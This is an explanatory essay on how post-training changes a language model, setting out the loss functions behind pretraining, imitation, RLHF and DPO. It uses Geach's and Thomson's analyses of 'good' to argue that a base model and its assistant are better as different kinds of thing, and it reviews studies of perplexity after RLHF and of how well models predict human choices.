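# Judging a fine-tuned language model as a text predictor and as an assistant

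## How a text predictor is turned into an assistant

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and computes the probability of each possible next piece of text. Companies build chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude from these networks in two phases. In pretraining, they adjust the network until it predicts a very large body of text well, which produces a base model. In post-training, they adjust the base model further so that its responses are useful to users.

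A base model and its post-trained version can respond differently to the same prompt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on post-training, illustrates this with the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base model Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then continues with what look like fragments of a web page, covering the governor of Florida that year, an executive order, a deadline under a gambling law, plant breeders' rights, and the weekday on which 2009 began. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by post-training that base model, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms, and stops. The difference can be larger when the prompt is a full question. After "What is the capital of France?" a base model may continue by asking for the capitals of Germany and Italy. Fortune (2022) reported the same behavior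 in GPT-3, the model OpenAI was then selling. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it could respond with more requests of the same kind.

The base model is working correctly when it follows one question about a capital with another, because questions on quiz sheets tend to follow each other this way. The continuation is poor only as a reply, and nobody has yet trained the network to give replies.

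### Scoring a predictor

Before a network can process text, software cuts the text into tokens: words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, usually of tens of thousands. Given the tokens so far, the network outputs a probability distribution over the next one, that is, a number between 0 and 1 for every token in the vocabulary, with all the numbers adding up to 1. To write, a program draws a token from this distribution, appends it and runs the network again. The probability of a whole text is the product of its steps:

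$$p(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $x_{<t}$ is everything before it. The log loss turns this product into an average penalty per token:

$$L=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

The penalty is zero where the network gave the actual next token probability 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches 0. Perplexity is the exponential of the log loss:

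$$\mathrm{PPL}=e^{L}$$

Perplexity expresses the network's uncertainty as a number of equally likely options, so lower is better. If the network assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to three successive tokens in a text, the average log loss is about 1.39 and the perplexity is 4, the same as if each token had been one of four equally likely options.

The logarithm has a particular virtue. Suppose that in some body of text a given opening continues with token $v$ at frequency $q(v)$, while the network assigns it $p(v)$. The average log loss at that point is

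$$\sum_v q(v)\ln\frac{1}{p(v)}=\sum_v q(v)\ln\frac{1}{q(v)}+\sum_v q(v)\ln\frac{q(v)}{p(v)}$$

The first sum on the right is the unpredictability of the text itself, which no network can reduce. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far $p$ is from $q$ and is zero only when the two are equal. The network that reproduces the text's frequencies exactly, including those of misprints and false beliefs, therefore gets the best score. Because the score depends on these frequencies, a perplexity means little unless the text is specified. That body of text, with its frequencies, is the reference distribution. By the predictor standard, a model is good if it assigns accurate probabilities to text from this distribution.

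Few developers want such a predictor for its own sake. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from the AI company Anthropic, says that developers pretrain on prediction because accurate prediction requires other abilities. For instance, a network needs something like the algorithm for long multiplication to correctly continue a worked solution of 347 × 28.

### What each stage of post-training rewards

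Post-training commonly begins with imitation. Developers collect requests paired with good answers, mark each speaker's turn with special tokens, and go on training with the same log loss as before. The text is different, though, and so is the set of tokens that count. As Lambert explains, developers normally leave the tokens of the request out of the loss, so that for a request $x$ and an answer $y$ the network minimizes

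$$L_{\text{imitation}}=-\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t}\ln p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

The network is still trained to predict text, but only the answers in one collection, not what users write. The collection can be quite narrow. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models for which the Allen Institute for AI has published every training stage. The imitation stage of the reasoning version used about 2.3 million examples, with answers written by other language models, mainly QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Much less training already changes the behavior. In an exercise that accompanies Lambert's book, a base model with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) initially rambles and repeats the prompt. After a few hundred training steps, it answers concisely and then stops.

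Preference fine-tuning comes next, and it works on whole answers. In its classic form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people look at two answers to one request and choose the better. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score $r(x,y)$ such that the difference between two scores predicts the choice:

$$P(y_c\succ y_r\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

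Here $y_c$ is the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one. Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of 2 means odds of about 88 percent. Developers then let the language model answer fresh requests and shift its parameters towards high-scoring answers, while a penalty discourages it from drifting far:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

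In this formula, $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of it from before this stage, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a simpler method from 2023, does not use a reward model. It replaces $r$ in the preference formula with $\beta\ln\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$, so training raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one.

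The KL penalty keeps only a little of the predictor's task. It compares the model with an earlier version of itself, on answers the model produces, and uses no outside text.

Preference training does more than reward resemblance to good text. Ettinger and colleagues started with a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model that had already been trained by imitation. When they trained it to imitate answers from a strong model, Qwen3 32B, its average over ten benchmarks fell from 70.3 to 64.5. They also paired the same answers with poor ones from a model about fifty times smaller than Qwen3 32B and trained the Olmo model to prefer the strong ones. This raised the average to 72.9. No person judged the pairs, because the bigger model's answer was automatically treated as the preferred one.

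For the last stage, developers turn to tasks whose answers a program can check. In Olmo 3 a mathematics answer earns 1 if it matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Programs written by the model must pass test cases, and answers to requests with precise constraints earn 1 only if they meet every constraint. Open conversation allows no such check, so there another language model grades the answer between 0 and 1. The model attempts each task several times, and each attempt receives an advantage

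$$A_i=r_i-\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}r_j$$

where $G$ is the number of attempts. Training makes the tokens of above-average attempts more probable and those of below-average attempts less so. If every attempt earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the task teaches nothing. The Olmo team also removed the KL penalty at this stage, which leaves only a cap on the size of each update. A correct solution earns its 1 however rare its wording is in any body of text, and the commonest wrong answer earns 0.

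None of these stages rewards predicting arbitrary text, with one well-known partial exception. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes how the company used imitation and RLHF to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, an early assistant. The training made the model worse at some academic language tasks. To counter this, OpenAI mixed in a small fraction of GPT-3's original training text during reinforcement learning and scored the model's predictions of that text by log likelihood, as in the original training.

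Post-training aims at a different standard, the assistant standard, by which a model is good if its answers serve the people who ask. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) described an early version of this standard as "helpful, honest, and harmless", and acknowledged that all three criteria are somewhat subjective. Their honesty criterion included that an assistant claiming 80 percent confidence should be right 80 percent of the time, so the two standards partly overlap. But they can rank models very differently. OpenAI's raters preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which was almost certainly the better predictor of ordinary web text.

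### Two saved versions of one network

Both standards can apply to "the same" model because each stage of training starts from the model the previous stage produced. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a study of the small model OLMo 2 1B, describes one such sequence. A middle stage starts from the parameters at pretraining step 1,907,359. Imitation follows the middle stage, then DPO, then two rounds of reinforcement learning. Each stage changes the parameter values but keeps the same architecture.

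"One network" here means two versions saved during such a course of training. Each maps a sequence of tokens to a distribution over the next token. Anyone who has the parameters can compute either version's perplexity on a set of newspaper articles, and can also send either version a request and judge the response.

A base model may have several fine-tuned versions, and a fine-tuned model may be trained from several others. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) follow three branches of training from a single Olmo 3 base model to find out where answers lose their variety. The first branch learns to reason at length before answering. The second learns to answer directly, and its imitation stage starts from the model that the first branch's imitation stage produced. The third skips imitation and preference training and goes straight to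 reinforcement learning. Lambert describes recent recipes in which developers train separate specialists, nine for Kimi K3 and more than ten for DeepSeek V4, and then teach a final model from all of them.

### Where the base model ends and the assistant begins

A base model can act somewhat like an assistant before any post-training. In 2021 Askell and colleagues placed 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in total, before the user's request. Two of the researchers had written them ad hoc. The models, which had up to 52 billion parameters, continued the text by responding as the helpful speaker. They also often avoided harmful behavior, although none of the sample conversations included a refusal of a dangerous request. The long prompt made small models somewhat worse at other tasks but had little effect on large ones.

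The prompt changed none of the network's parameters, so the network was exactly as good a predictor as before. The prompt only made a helpful reply the likely continuation. Marks and colleagues call such systems "rudimentary" assistants that still work as predictive models. Askell and colleagues also trained a network to give, without the prompt, the probabilities that the original gave with it. For a text $X$ and a prompt $C$, this means giving $P(X\mid C)$ in place of $P(X)$. The trained network treats any text as if it followed those 14 conversations. They also expected prompting to have limits, because a prompted model might only imitate an honest speaker from its training text, for example by implying that it can book a flight.

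The term "base model" has also become less clear because some base models are no longer trained simply on text as people happened to write it. Olmo 3 is a documented case. Ettinger and colleagues pretrained its base model on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, and even at this stage they chose the data with tasks in mind. They trained many small models on different blends of sources and used the results to find the blend with the lowest expected log loss on benchmark tasks. Among web pages, that blend heavily favored science, mathematics and software.

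The model then went through a middle stage of training on 100 billion curated tokens. About a third of them come from web pages and PDF documents. Roughly 14 percent are the kind of material used in post-training: requests with answers, and "thinking traces", in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The rest are code, synthetic mathematics, and synthetic questions with answers. The developers chose this mixture because it did better in a trial that held the total number of tokens constant. It averaged 50.7 on tests for base models, against 48.8 for a version without the requests and traces.

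The training data for Olmo 3 Base includes more than a million examples from an assistant's training set, but without the special tokens that mark speakers' turns. In trials with those tokens in the data, the base model printed them in its own output, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, dropped from 49.43 to 0, mainly because the grading software could no longer find the answers. The final mixture separates the turns with blank lines instead.

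Comparing a recent base model with its assistant therefore covers only the last part of the change, and may understate the whole. With Olmo 3, a researcher can go back to a version from before the middle stage, because the institute released all its saved versions. Qwen 3 32B, a popular open model, has no public base version to compare with.

Measurements on a range of models suggest that post-training usually makes a network worse by the predictor standard, in that the assistant gives ordinary text lower probability, its probabilities match its accuracy less closely, and its answers vary less. This change may be a loss, damage to an ability the network had, even if the damage is worth accepting. It may be a gain, since the network now does what its developers wanted from the start and prediction was only the means. Or it may be a change of kind, in which a text predictor has become something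 else, perhaps one of the many characters the predictor could write, and the two versions can no longer be compared on a single scale.

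## Why "better" depends on the kind of thing judged

Calling post-training a loss or a gain means judging one network better than another. Philosophers have examined such judgments mostly through the word "good", and much of their discussion goes back to Peter Geach's short 1956 article *Good and Evil*.

### Geach's test

The British philosopher Geach distinguished predicative adjectives from attributive ones. An adjective A is predicative if "x is an A B", where B is a noun, splits into "x is a B" and "x is A". "Red" is predicative, because a red book is a book and is red. If the sentence does not split this way, the adjective is attributive. "Small" is attributive, because a small elephant is still a large animal. If "x is a small elephant" meant "x is an elephant" and "x is small", x would also be a small animal, since every elephant is an animal.

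Geach argued that "good" and "bad" are always attributive. In his best-known argument, one observer sees that a distant object is red but cannot tell what it is. A colour-blind friend with sharper eyes sees that it is a car. Together they learn that it is a red car. They could not learn in the same way that it is a good car, with one reporting that it is good and the other that it is a car, because the first observer could not tell that it was good without some idea of what it was.

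The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson restated the test with two kinds of thing. According to Thomson, in *Normativity* (2008), an adjective is predicative only if this inference holds for any two kinds $K_1$ and $K_2$:

$$\text{x is an [adjective] } K_1,\quad \text{x is a } K_2\ \Rightarrow\ \text{x is an [adjective] } K_2$$

A red car that is a Mercedes is a red Mercedes. But a good tennis player who also plays chess may be a terrible chess player. So being a good tennis player does not mean being good and being a tennis player. If it did, this person would be good and a chess player, and therefore a good chess player.

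For the same reason, one person can be "a good philosopher but a bad stylist" without contradiction. In Thomson's example, someone choosing a tennis team says of Alfred, "He's good", and someone choosing a chess team says, "He's bad". They can both be right, because listeners can fill in the words each speaker left out. When listeners can't do this, the sentence is incomplete. Thomson imagines a grocer who points to a melon and says, "That one's good", but the customer learns nothing about the melon, because the grocer then explains that he meant only that it is a good thing and has no idea whether it is a good melon.

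Geach argued that even "Peter is good" relies on a noun, because anyone who uses a name already has one in mind. A guest in a country house who overhears talk of "Seggie" cannot follow the conversation without knowing whether Seggie is a man, a Highland stream, a village or a dog. But the judgment may rely on a different noun from the one associated with the name. Charles Pigden, in *Geach on 'Good'* (1990), observes that "John Locke is good" probably means that Locke was a good philosopher, not that he was a good man. Similarly, "GPT-3 is good" might be about its predictions or its replies.

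What makes a thing good depends on its kind, but that doesn't make goodness a matter of opinion. Geach compared "good" with "square of". You can't get the square of every number by multiplying by the same number, yet each number has a definite square. Likewise, no single description fits both good knives and good stomachs, but once it is clear what a knife is, whether a particular knife is good doesn't depend on anyone's taste.

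Sometimes the missing words are a phrase such as "for use in making cheesecake" or "with children" rather than a noun. Thomson lists these as ways of being good without being a good anything in particular. Wolfsdorf's *On Goodness* discusses a related proposal by Zoltán Szabó, in which "good" contains a variable and the context determines which way of being good it stands for. The noun is a strong clue, but not the only one. A stage manager who asks for a good knife, for example, may want one that cannot cut. On either account, "good" needs a kind or a respect before anyone can check whether the judgment is true.

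### Comparing two versions of a network

The full form of a comparison is "x is a better K than y", where K is a kind of thing and both x and y must be Ks. People argue about whether Tiger Woods, a golfer, is greater than Michael Jordan, a basketball player. Wiland (2018), in *The Problem of Evil and the Grammar of Goodness*, explains that they can do so only because both men are athletes and the phrase "great athlete" makes sense.

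Let $b$ be a base model and $a$ the assistant that developers trained from it, and write $x>_K y$ for "x is a better K than y". The usual result of post-training is then

$$b>_{\text{predictor}}a\qquad\text{and}\qquad a>_{\text{assistant}}b$$

These two statements are consistent. Without the subscripts, they would contradict each other, because each network would be better than the other. Anyone who accepts both measurements therefore has to specify whether a network is better as a text predictor or as an assistant. "Fine-tuning made the model worse" is incomplete in the same way as the grocer's remark, although a reader can often guess the missing noun.

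The point about pooling also applies to evaluations. The small InstructGPT model is a predictor as well as an assistant, but beating GPT-3 as an assistant doesn't show that it is the better predictor, just as being good at tennis doesn't make a tennis player who also plays chess good at chess.

Whether a model is a better predictor depends on the reference distribution, meaning the kind of text it is tested on. A network trained to imitate the answers in one collection may well become better at predicting such answers and worse at predicting newspaper articles.

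### Does "good" describe or recommend?

Geach's main opponents were moral philosophers at Oxford, among them R. M. Hare. Hare accepted that "good" is attributive but thought its primary use was to commend. On this view, "That is a good book" means something like "I recommend that book". The Oxford philosophers argued that the qualities of a good knife differ from those of a good stomach, so commendation must be the only constant in the meaning of "good".

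Geach thought this was a plain fallacy, like supposing that "square of" means "double of" because the square of 2 is also its double. He also gave examples of people calling something good without recommending it. Someone who calls a man a good burglar is not normally commending him, and someone who understands cricket but does not care about it can describe a pitch as good for batting.

Another Oxford argument was that a person can apparently understand "good hygrometer" without knowing what a hygrometer is for (it measures humidity), so "good" must have a meaning that does not depend on any description. Geach replied that this person does not really know what "hygrometer" means, and so does not know what "good hygrometer" means either. The person knows only how to find out, just as someone can know how to calculate the square of Sark's population without yet knowing the population.

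In 1957 Hare replied that Geach himself had written that a person who wants an A will normally choose a good A. Hare argued that "good" therefore guides choice, which only a word that is at least partly prescriptive can do. Pigden considers this a fair retort, because Geach had never explained why people choose good things. Pigden explains it by defining a good X as one that is, or does, to a high or satisfactory degree, what Xs are supposed to be or do. People mostly buy tools for the jobs the tools are supposed to do, so a factual statement that a tool does its job well gives them a reason to choose it. It gives no such reason to people with other aims. Pigden notes that a bad breadknife might make a better murder weapon, and someone short of money may prefer a bad but cheap tool.

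Pigden's explanation seems better here because it allows us to describe something as better without recommending it. A researcher can establish from log losses that a base model is the better predictor without recommending it to somebody who wants help with a letter. Hare's view would not change the comparison much, because someone who commends a model by calling it "good" still commends it as a predictor or as an assistant.

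### Uses of "good" that name no kind

Geach claimed that "good" is always attributive, and Pigden thinks this goes too far. His example is a nuclear missile that works very well. He thinks it is bad, indeed evil, though it is not bad as a missile or as a weapon. He cannot just mean that it is a bad artefact, because "artefact" either carries no standard or carries one of efficiency, which the missile meets. A defender of Geach could suggest that it is a bad peace-keeping device. Pigden answers that this would be a reason for thinking the missile bad, but is not all that he means by calling it bad. He also cites *1066 and All That*, a 1930 parody of school history, in which a Good King can be a Bad Man and all sorts of events are Good Things.

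The split test cannot rule out such uses. Thomson, who mostly agrees with Geach, uses the word "famous" to show why. A famous novelist who is also a physicist need not be a famous physicist, so "famous" fails the test. But a person can also be simply famous (well known). "Good" might have two uses in the same way. Pigden makes a similar point about the distant car: we tend to read "good" attributively in "good car", but it may have another meaning in other sentences.

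Thomson argues against a second use of "good" because she cannot find a property for it to name. She suggests that philosophers who ask whether pleasure is good want to know whether people ought to promote it. But they could ask that directly, so they seem to have in mind a further property that would explain why people ought to promote pleasure. That property cannot be goodness in some respect, because everything is good in some respect, even if only as an example in a discussion. She finds no other candidate convincing.

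States of affairs are the hardest cases for this view. Geach held that "event" is too empty a word to set a standard. Julius Caesar's murder was a bad thing to happen to a living organism and a good fate for a man who wanted people to worship him, but in Geach's view it makes no sense to ask whether it was a good event. Cosker-Rowland (2015), in *In defence of good simpliciter*, points out that people say it is good that the Nazis lost the war, and seem to mean more than that it was good for many people. People have also long debated whether democracy has value beyond its benefits to anyone. Cosker-Rowland argues that these would not be real debates if "good" always needed a kind, a purpose or a beneficiary.

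As a compromise, Lenman (2018) proposes in *Thomson on Goodness* that a good state of affairs is one that it would be just and generous to welcome. For example, George and Joy's happy marriage is bad for Algernon, George's rival in love, but Algernon can still agree that it is a good thing, and he will welcome it if he is just and generous. This proposal makes sense of the everyday remark that something is "a good thing" without requiring a general property of goodness that all good things share.

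These examples make Geach's "always" hard to defend. They do not justify comparing two networks without saying what kind of thing they are being judged as, because even Pigden writes that nobody would deny the attributive use, and "better predictor" and "better assistant" are clear instances of it. It may be a good thing, in Lenman's sense or a stronger one, that OpenAI made InstructGPT, but that judgment concerns the company's action and its results, and does not settle which of the two networks predicts web pages better.

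### Which nouns supply a standard

Some nouns cannot take the place of K. Thomson calls a kind "goodness-fixing" if being a thing of that kind itself sets the standard for being a good one. Anyone who understands that a toaster is for toasting, for example, knows roughly what a good toaster does. Some pebbles are good for skimming across water but, as Lenman explains, that does not make them good as pebbles. He also distinguishes a good K from a good specimen of a K. A collector can own a good specimen of a lump of quartz, although being a lump of quartz sets no standard of goodness.

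Like "pebble", "neural network" doesn't set a standard for being good. A network whose parameters are still random is as much a neural network as GPT-3 is. A textbook might print a diagram of a good specimen, with clear layers and few connections. When engineers call a network good, they usually mean good at a particular task, and the task sets the standard. A narrower noun can therefore set a standard where a broader one does not, as Lenman suggests about "human act" and "act".

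"Next-token predictor" is narrower, but it has two senses. In the technical sense, it covers anything that outputs a probability for each possible next token. A program that gives each of 50,000 tokens a probability of 1/50,000 qualifies. Its perplexity is 50,000 on any text, which is not a fault under this definition. In the functional sense, a predictor's purpose is to predict, as a hygrometer's is to measure humidity, and the program is useless for that purpose. A base model and the assistant made from it are both predictors in the technical sense, but it is less clear that the assistant is still one in the functional sense.

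"Assistant" is the name of a role, much like "farmer". Pigden says that to know what a farmer is, one has to know what farmers are supposed to do. He adds that conservationists, commercial farmers and neighbours may want different things from a farmer. Similarly, the person asking an AI assistant a question, the company that runs it and other people affected by the answer may want different things from it. Knowing what an assistant is still rules out many behaviours. For example, nobody wants an assistant that responds to a question about the capital of France with a question about the capital of Germany. But that knowledge may not be enough to rank a bolder assistant against a more cautious one.

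"Language model" is the most confusing term because people use it for both predictors and assistants. In its technical sense, it means a model of language, specifically a probability distribution over texts. The predictor standard fits this sense because a model of something is better the more accurately it represents that thing. In everyday speech, the term now also covers products such as ChatGPT and Claude, which people judge by their answers. Two people could therefore agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether post-training produces "a better language model", because they have different kinds of thing in mind. They could use the term as a shared category for comparing networks, as "athlete" is for comparing Woods and Jordan, only if they first agreed on how much prediction and helpfulness each count.

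Standards can also change while the noun stays the same. In *Not a Good Fix*, Klenk and van de Poel (2023) give the example of the Junkers G.38, an airliner that carried up to 34 passengers in great comfort. It was an excellent civil aircraft in the 1930s but is not a good one today, because it is deafening and holds too few people. They argue that Thomson's theory, in which the kind sets the standard, cannot explain this change. If "civil aircraft" still refers to the same kind, the standard should not have changed. If it now refers to a different kind, people in the 1930s and people today only appear to disagree about the G.38, because they are judging it as different kinds of thing.

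This is a serious problem if the noun is the only source of the standard. Pigden's definition avoids it, because what people require of aircraft can be conventional and can change. Scanlon (2023), in *Understanding Good of a Kind and Good for in Terms of Reasons*, proposes that the standard consists of the reasons that make up a point of view. From a passenger's point of view, noise is a reason against an aircraft, and arguably a stronger one once quieter aircraft exist. The standard for assistants changes in the same way. InstructGPT may have been a good assistant in 2022, but the same parameters would make a poor one in 2026. Thomson's idea still helps separate nouns that carry some standard from those that carry none, even if it does not explain where every detail of the standard comes from.

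### What makes a tool the kind of tool it is

One object often belongs to several kinds. Wiland mentions that the same object can be a good or bad music player, doorstop, theft deterrent or anniversary present. This causes no problems when speakers name the kind they mean, but calling an object damaged or defective without naming a kind assumes that one of its kinds takes priority. For things people make, the priority might come from what their makers intended, how people use them, or the history that explains why such things exist.

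A decorator starts using an old wood chisel to lever the lids off paint tins. The sharp edge chips, so the decorator grinds it blunt, which makes the tool worse as a chisel but better as a tin opener.

If the maker's intention fixes the kind, the tool is still a chisel, and the decorator has damaged it. This account also explains why a toaster that leaves the factory unable to heat anything is a bad toaster and not some other kind of thing, because its makers meant it to toast. But intention is not enough, since nobody can make a chisel out of butter. Pigden, following the philosophers Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny, also notes that a thing can belong to an artefactual kind without anyone having manufactured it. A stone that someone keeps as a paperweight is a plausible example. It is also unclear whether the maker's intention or the decorator's counts once the decorator has reshaped the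 blade.

If actual use fixes the kind, the tool is a tin opener, and the grinding improved it. This explains the paperweight, but it makes changing a thing's kind too easy. A murderer who picks up a bad breadknife uses it for a non-standard purpose, but it is still a bad breadknife. A toaster that has never left its box has never been used, yet it may be an excellent toaster. Requiring regular use would solve the breadknife problem. There would then be no definite moment when the decorator's chisel became a tin opener, which is perhaps acceptable. The unused toaster would still be a problem, unless the use of other toasters counts.

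The historical account borrows an idea from biology. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping sound, but its function is pumping, because pumping kept the animal's ancestors alive and so explains why the animal has a heart. Tools have a similar history. Pigden remarks that artefacts would not exist unless enough people needed them to create a market, and toolmakers keep producing chisels because earlier chisels cut wood. By this account, the decorator's tool is still a chisel after the grinding. But if a manufacturer notices how well it opens tins and begins to sell copies, the copies are tin openers, even though they may be physically identical to the blunted chisel. That result is odd but tolerable. Inventions are harder for the account to explain, since the first toaster was surely a toaster even though there were no earlier ones.

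No single account is always right. The accounts give the same answer in ordinary cases, where makers, buyers and users want the same thing from a tool, but different answers when somebody uses it for a new purpose. In those cases, saying what the tool is good or bad at is usually more informative than insisting on what it really is.

The accounts disagree even about a base model, which nobody has fine-tuned. If the maker's intention decides what kind of thing it is, a base model is often an unfinished assistant, because developers often build one in order to make an assistant, as Marks and colleagues describe. If its history decides, it is a predictor, because its parameters have the values they have on account of those values lowering the log loss on text. Evolution explains traits in a similar way, although training does not breed and discard copies. If use decides, the kind can change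 from one occasion to the next. An unaltered network did the work of an assistant with the sample conversations of Askell and colleagues in its prompt, but not without them. Post-training adds to the network's history, since answers that score well then shape the parameters. Whether this changes the network's kind depends partly on which account one accepts.

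## Fine-tuned models as predictors of text and of people

The choice of reference distribution can reverse a comparison between two predictors. Suppose an opening can continue in three ways. In one body of text the continuations have the frequencies A = (0.50, 0.30, 0.20). In another they have the frequencies B = (0.179, 0.292, 0.529), which is A after a shift of probability towards the continuations that a reward model scores higher. Model 1 assigns the probabilities A, and model 2 assigns B. On text that follows A, model 2 has an average log loss of

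$$0.50\ln\frac{1}{0.179}+0.30\ln\frac{1}{0.292}+0.20\ln\frac{1}{0.529}\approx 1.357$$

and so a perplexity of $e^{1.357}\approx 3.88$. The same calculation gives the other three perplexities:

| | Text that follows A | Text that follows B |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 (assigns A) | 2.80 | 3.77 |
| Model 2 (assigns B) | 3.88 | 2.73 |

Each model predicts its own kind of text better than the other model does. On a mixture of the two kinds, model 1 predicts better only when about half or more of the text follows A.

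The two winning scores also show what happens when a model predicts its own output. A model's average log loss on text it sampled itself measures only how unpredictable its output is. A model that always wrote the same sentence would have a perplexity of 1 on its own text, the best possible score, and could still predict all other text badly.

### Perplexity after RLHF

Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) made an early systematic comparison on real text in *Predicting vs. Acting*. They measured perplexity on nine collections of text for two families of base models, Llama 2 and OLMo, and for assistants that developers had made from them by RLHF. Three collections were typical pretraining material: Wikipedia, a large web crawl, and research papers. Two contained news stories and papers published after the models were finished. The other four were closer to an assistant's work, with one set of instructions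 and answers and three sets of chats.

The RLHF models had higher perplexity than their base models on all the text tested. This is unsurprising for web pages, which RLHF does not train a model to predict. The result for chats is more informative, because human volunteers wrote both the requests and the replies in one of the chat collections, OASST1. If RLHF had simply moved the network from predicting web pages to predicting helpful conversations, the RLHF models should have had lower perplexity than their base models on OASST1.

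The assistants did have lower perplexity on one kind of text, their own output. When an RLHF model continued its own text, its most probable token had an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for the base models. This high confidence did not extend to text written by people, where the RLHF models gave a non-negligible probability (more than one in a hundred million) to slightly more tokens than the base models did.

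Li and colleagues then tested whether RLHF had only exaggerated the probabilities while leaving the tokens in the right order, which would be enough to raise perplexity. They used passages from LAMBADA, a dataset in which the model has to guess the last word, and counted how many wrong tokens the model ranked above the right one. The average was 7.62 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 9.99 for its chat version. For the 70-billion-parameter models, it was 6.18 and 8.64. So the ranking got worse too, although the larger chat model's first guess was right almost as often as its base model's (66.5 percent of the time against 67.6).

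Both versions also received further training on text from each collection, and the base models stayed ahead, even on the chats. This shows that the lost accuracy is hard to recover, but not that the loss is permanent. The base models started ahead and the extra training was the same for both versions, so a longer run might have closed the gap. The experiments also cover only a few models, without repeated runs from different random seeds.

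### Anchor spans and the argument from planning

A study by Li and colleagues may help explain why training for good answers makes a model so sure of its own text. They sampled 100 answers to each of 80 prompts and aligned them with software that biologists use to compare DNA and protein sequences. They then looked for "anchor spans", stretches of at least 30 characters that appear at the same place in at least a fifth of the answers. When they asked an RLHF model about the main differences between Python and JavaScript, nearly all of its answers contained several long spans, word for word and in the same order, with varying text in between. Base models showed no such structure. The researchers had restricted the base models' sampling so that both kinds of model produced a similar variety of short word sequences, so more repetition by the assistants can't alone explain the difference.

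They suggest that anchor spans work like the headings of an outline. A model writes one token at a time and cannot go back. If each token had an independent 1 percent chance of sending the answer off course, a 500-token answer would stay on course less than 1 percent of the time. A model that is nearly certain to reach a particular sentence can write towards it.

To make the argument more general, they use the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a situation $s$ for an agent:

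$$V(s)=\max_{a}\Big\{R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')\Big\}$$

The agent picks the action $a$ with the highest sum of immediate reward $R$ and expected later value, discounted by $\gamma$. $P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that the action leads to situation $s'$. If $P$ is the same whatever the agent does, planning is pointless. An agent that can choose the next situation outright does at least as well as one with the same options whose actions sometimes misfire. An agent therefore gains by making its own future predictable, whereas a predictor of human text has to preserve all the uncertainty in the text. Li and colleagues conclude that a network of fixed capacity cannot avoid some trade-off between acting and predicting.

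The argument explains why an assistant would be confident about its own answers, but it is less clear why the assistant should get worse at predicting newspaper articles. A network computes a separate distribution for every context, so it could be confident in the middle of its own reply and uncertain in the middle of someone else's article. A program could also keep both networks, and send requests to the assistant and all other text to the base model. Li and colleagues themselves propose a system that switches between the two. Such a system would meet both standards but would have to store more parameters. Whether the trade-off is necessary therefore depends on how much capacity the two jobs need together, and anchor spans provide no evidence about that.

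Predicting text and being a good assistant conflict in one place, right after a user's question and the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The network has to output a single distribution there, so if human volunteers continue with frequencies A and the best policy for an assistant is a different distribution B, it cannot match both. This may partly explain why the RLHF models did badly on human-written chats, where the text most resembles their own task. Even here, a different marker for volunteers' replies would give the network a separate context for each distribution.

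Fine-tuned models' higher perplexity on ordinary text seems to result from current fine-tuning methods, which rarely reward a model for predicting such text. InstructGPT was an exception, because OpenAI mixed text from the original training data into its fine-tuning.

### Predicting what people choose

A reference distribution can also consist of people's decisions. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) collected transcripts of psychology experiments in a dataset called Psych-201, which covers 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses. Each transcript gives one participant's whole session in plain text, including the instructions, what the participant saw and every response. In one experiment, participants see strings such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" and press one key if the string is a real word and another if it isn't.

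The measure is again the log loss, but only on the participants' responses. The researchers compared base models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families with versions that developers had post-trained to follow instructions, reason step by step, or process images.

The base model predicted people better in almost every comparison. The researchers report the differences as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. The average was 0.11 for instruction-tuned models, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for vision models.

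These effects are small, since even a d of 0.2 is conventionally considered small. If the losses were normally distributed, a d of 0.14 would mean that a randomly chosen response had a higher loss under the reasoning model than another randomly chosen response had under the base model about 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no difference. The differences are notable for how consistently they point the same way across model families, sizes and types of training.

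The gap has also grown. For instruction-tuned Qwen models, average d rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models got better at predicting people over the same generations, so weaker base models do not explain the growing gap. Binz and colleagues suggest that newer post-training is responsible. That is plausible, but the generations differ in many ways, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

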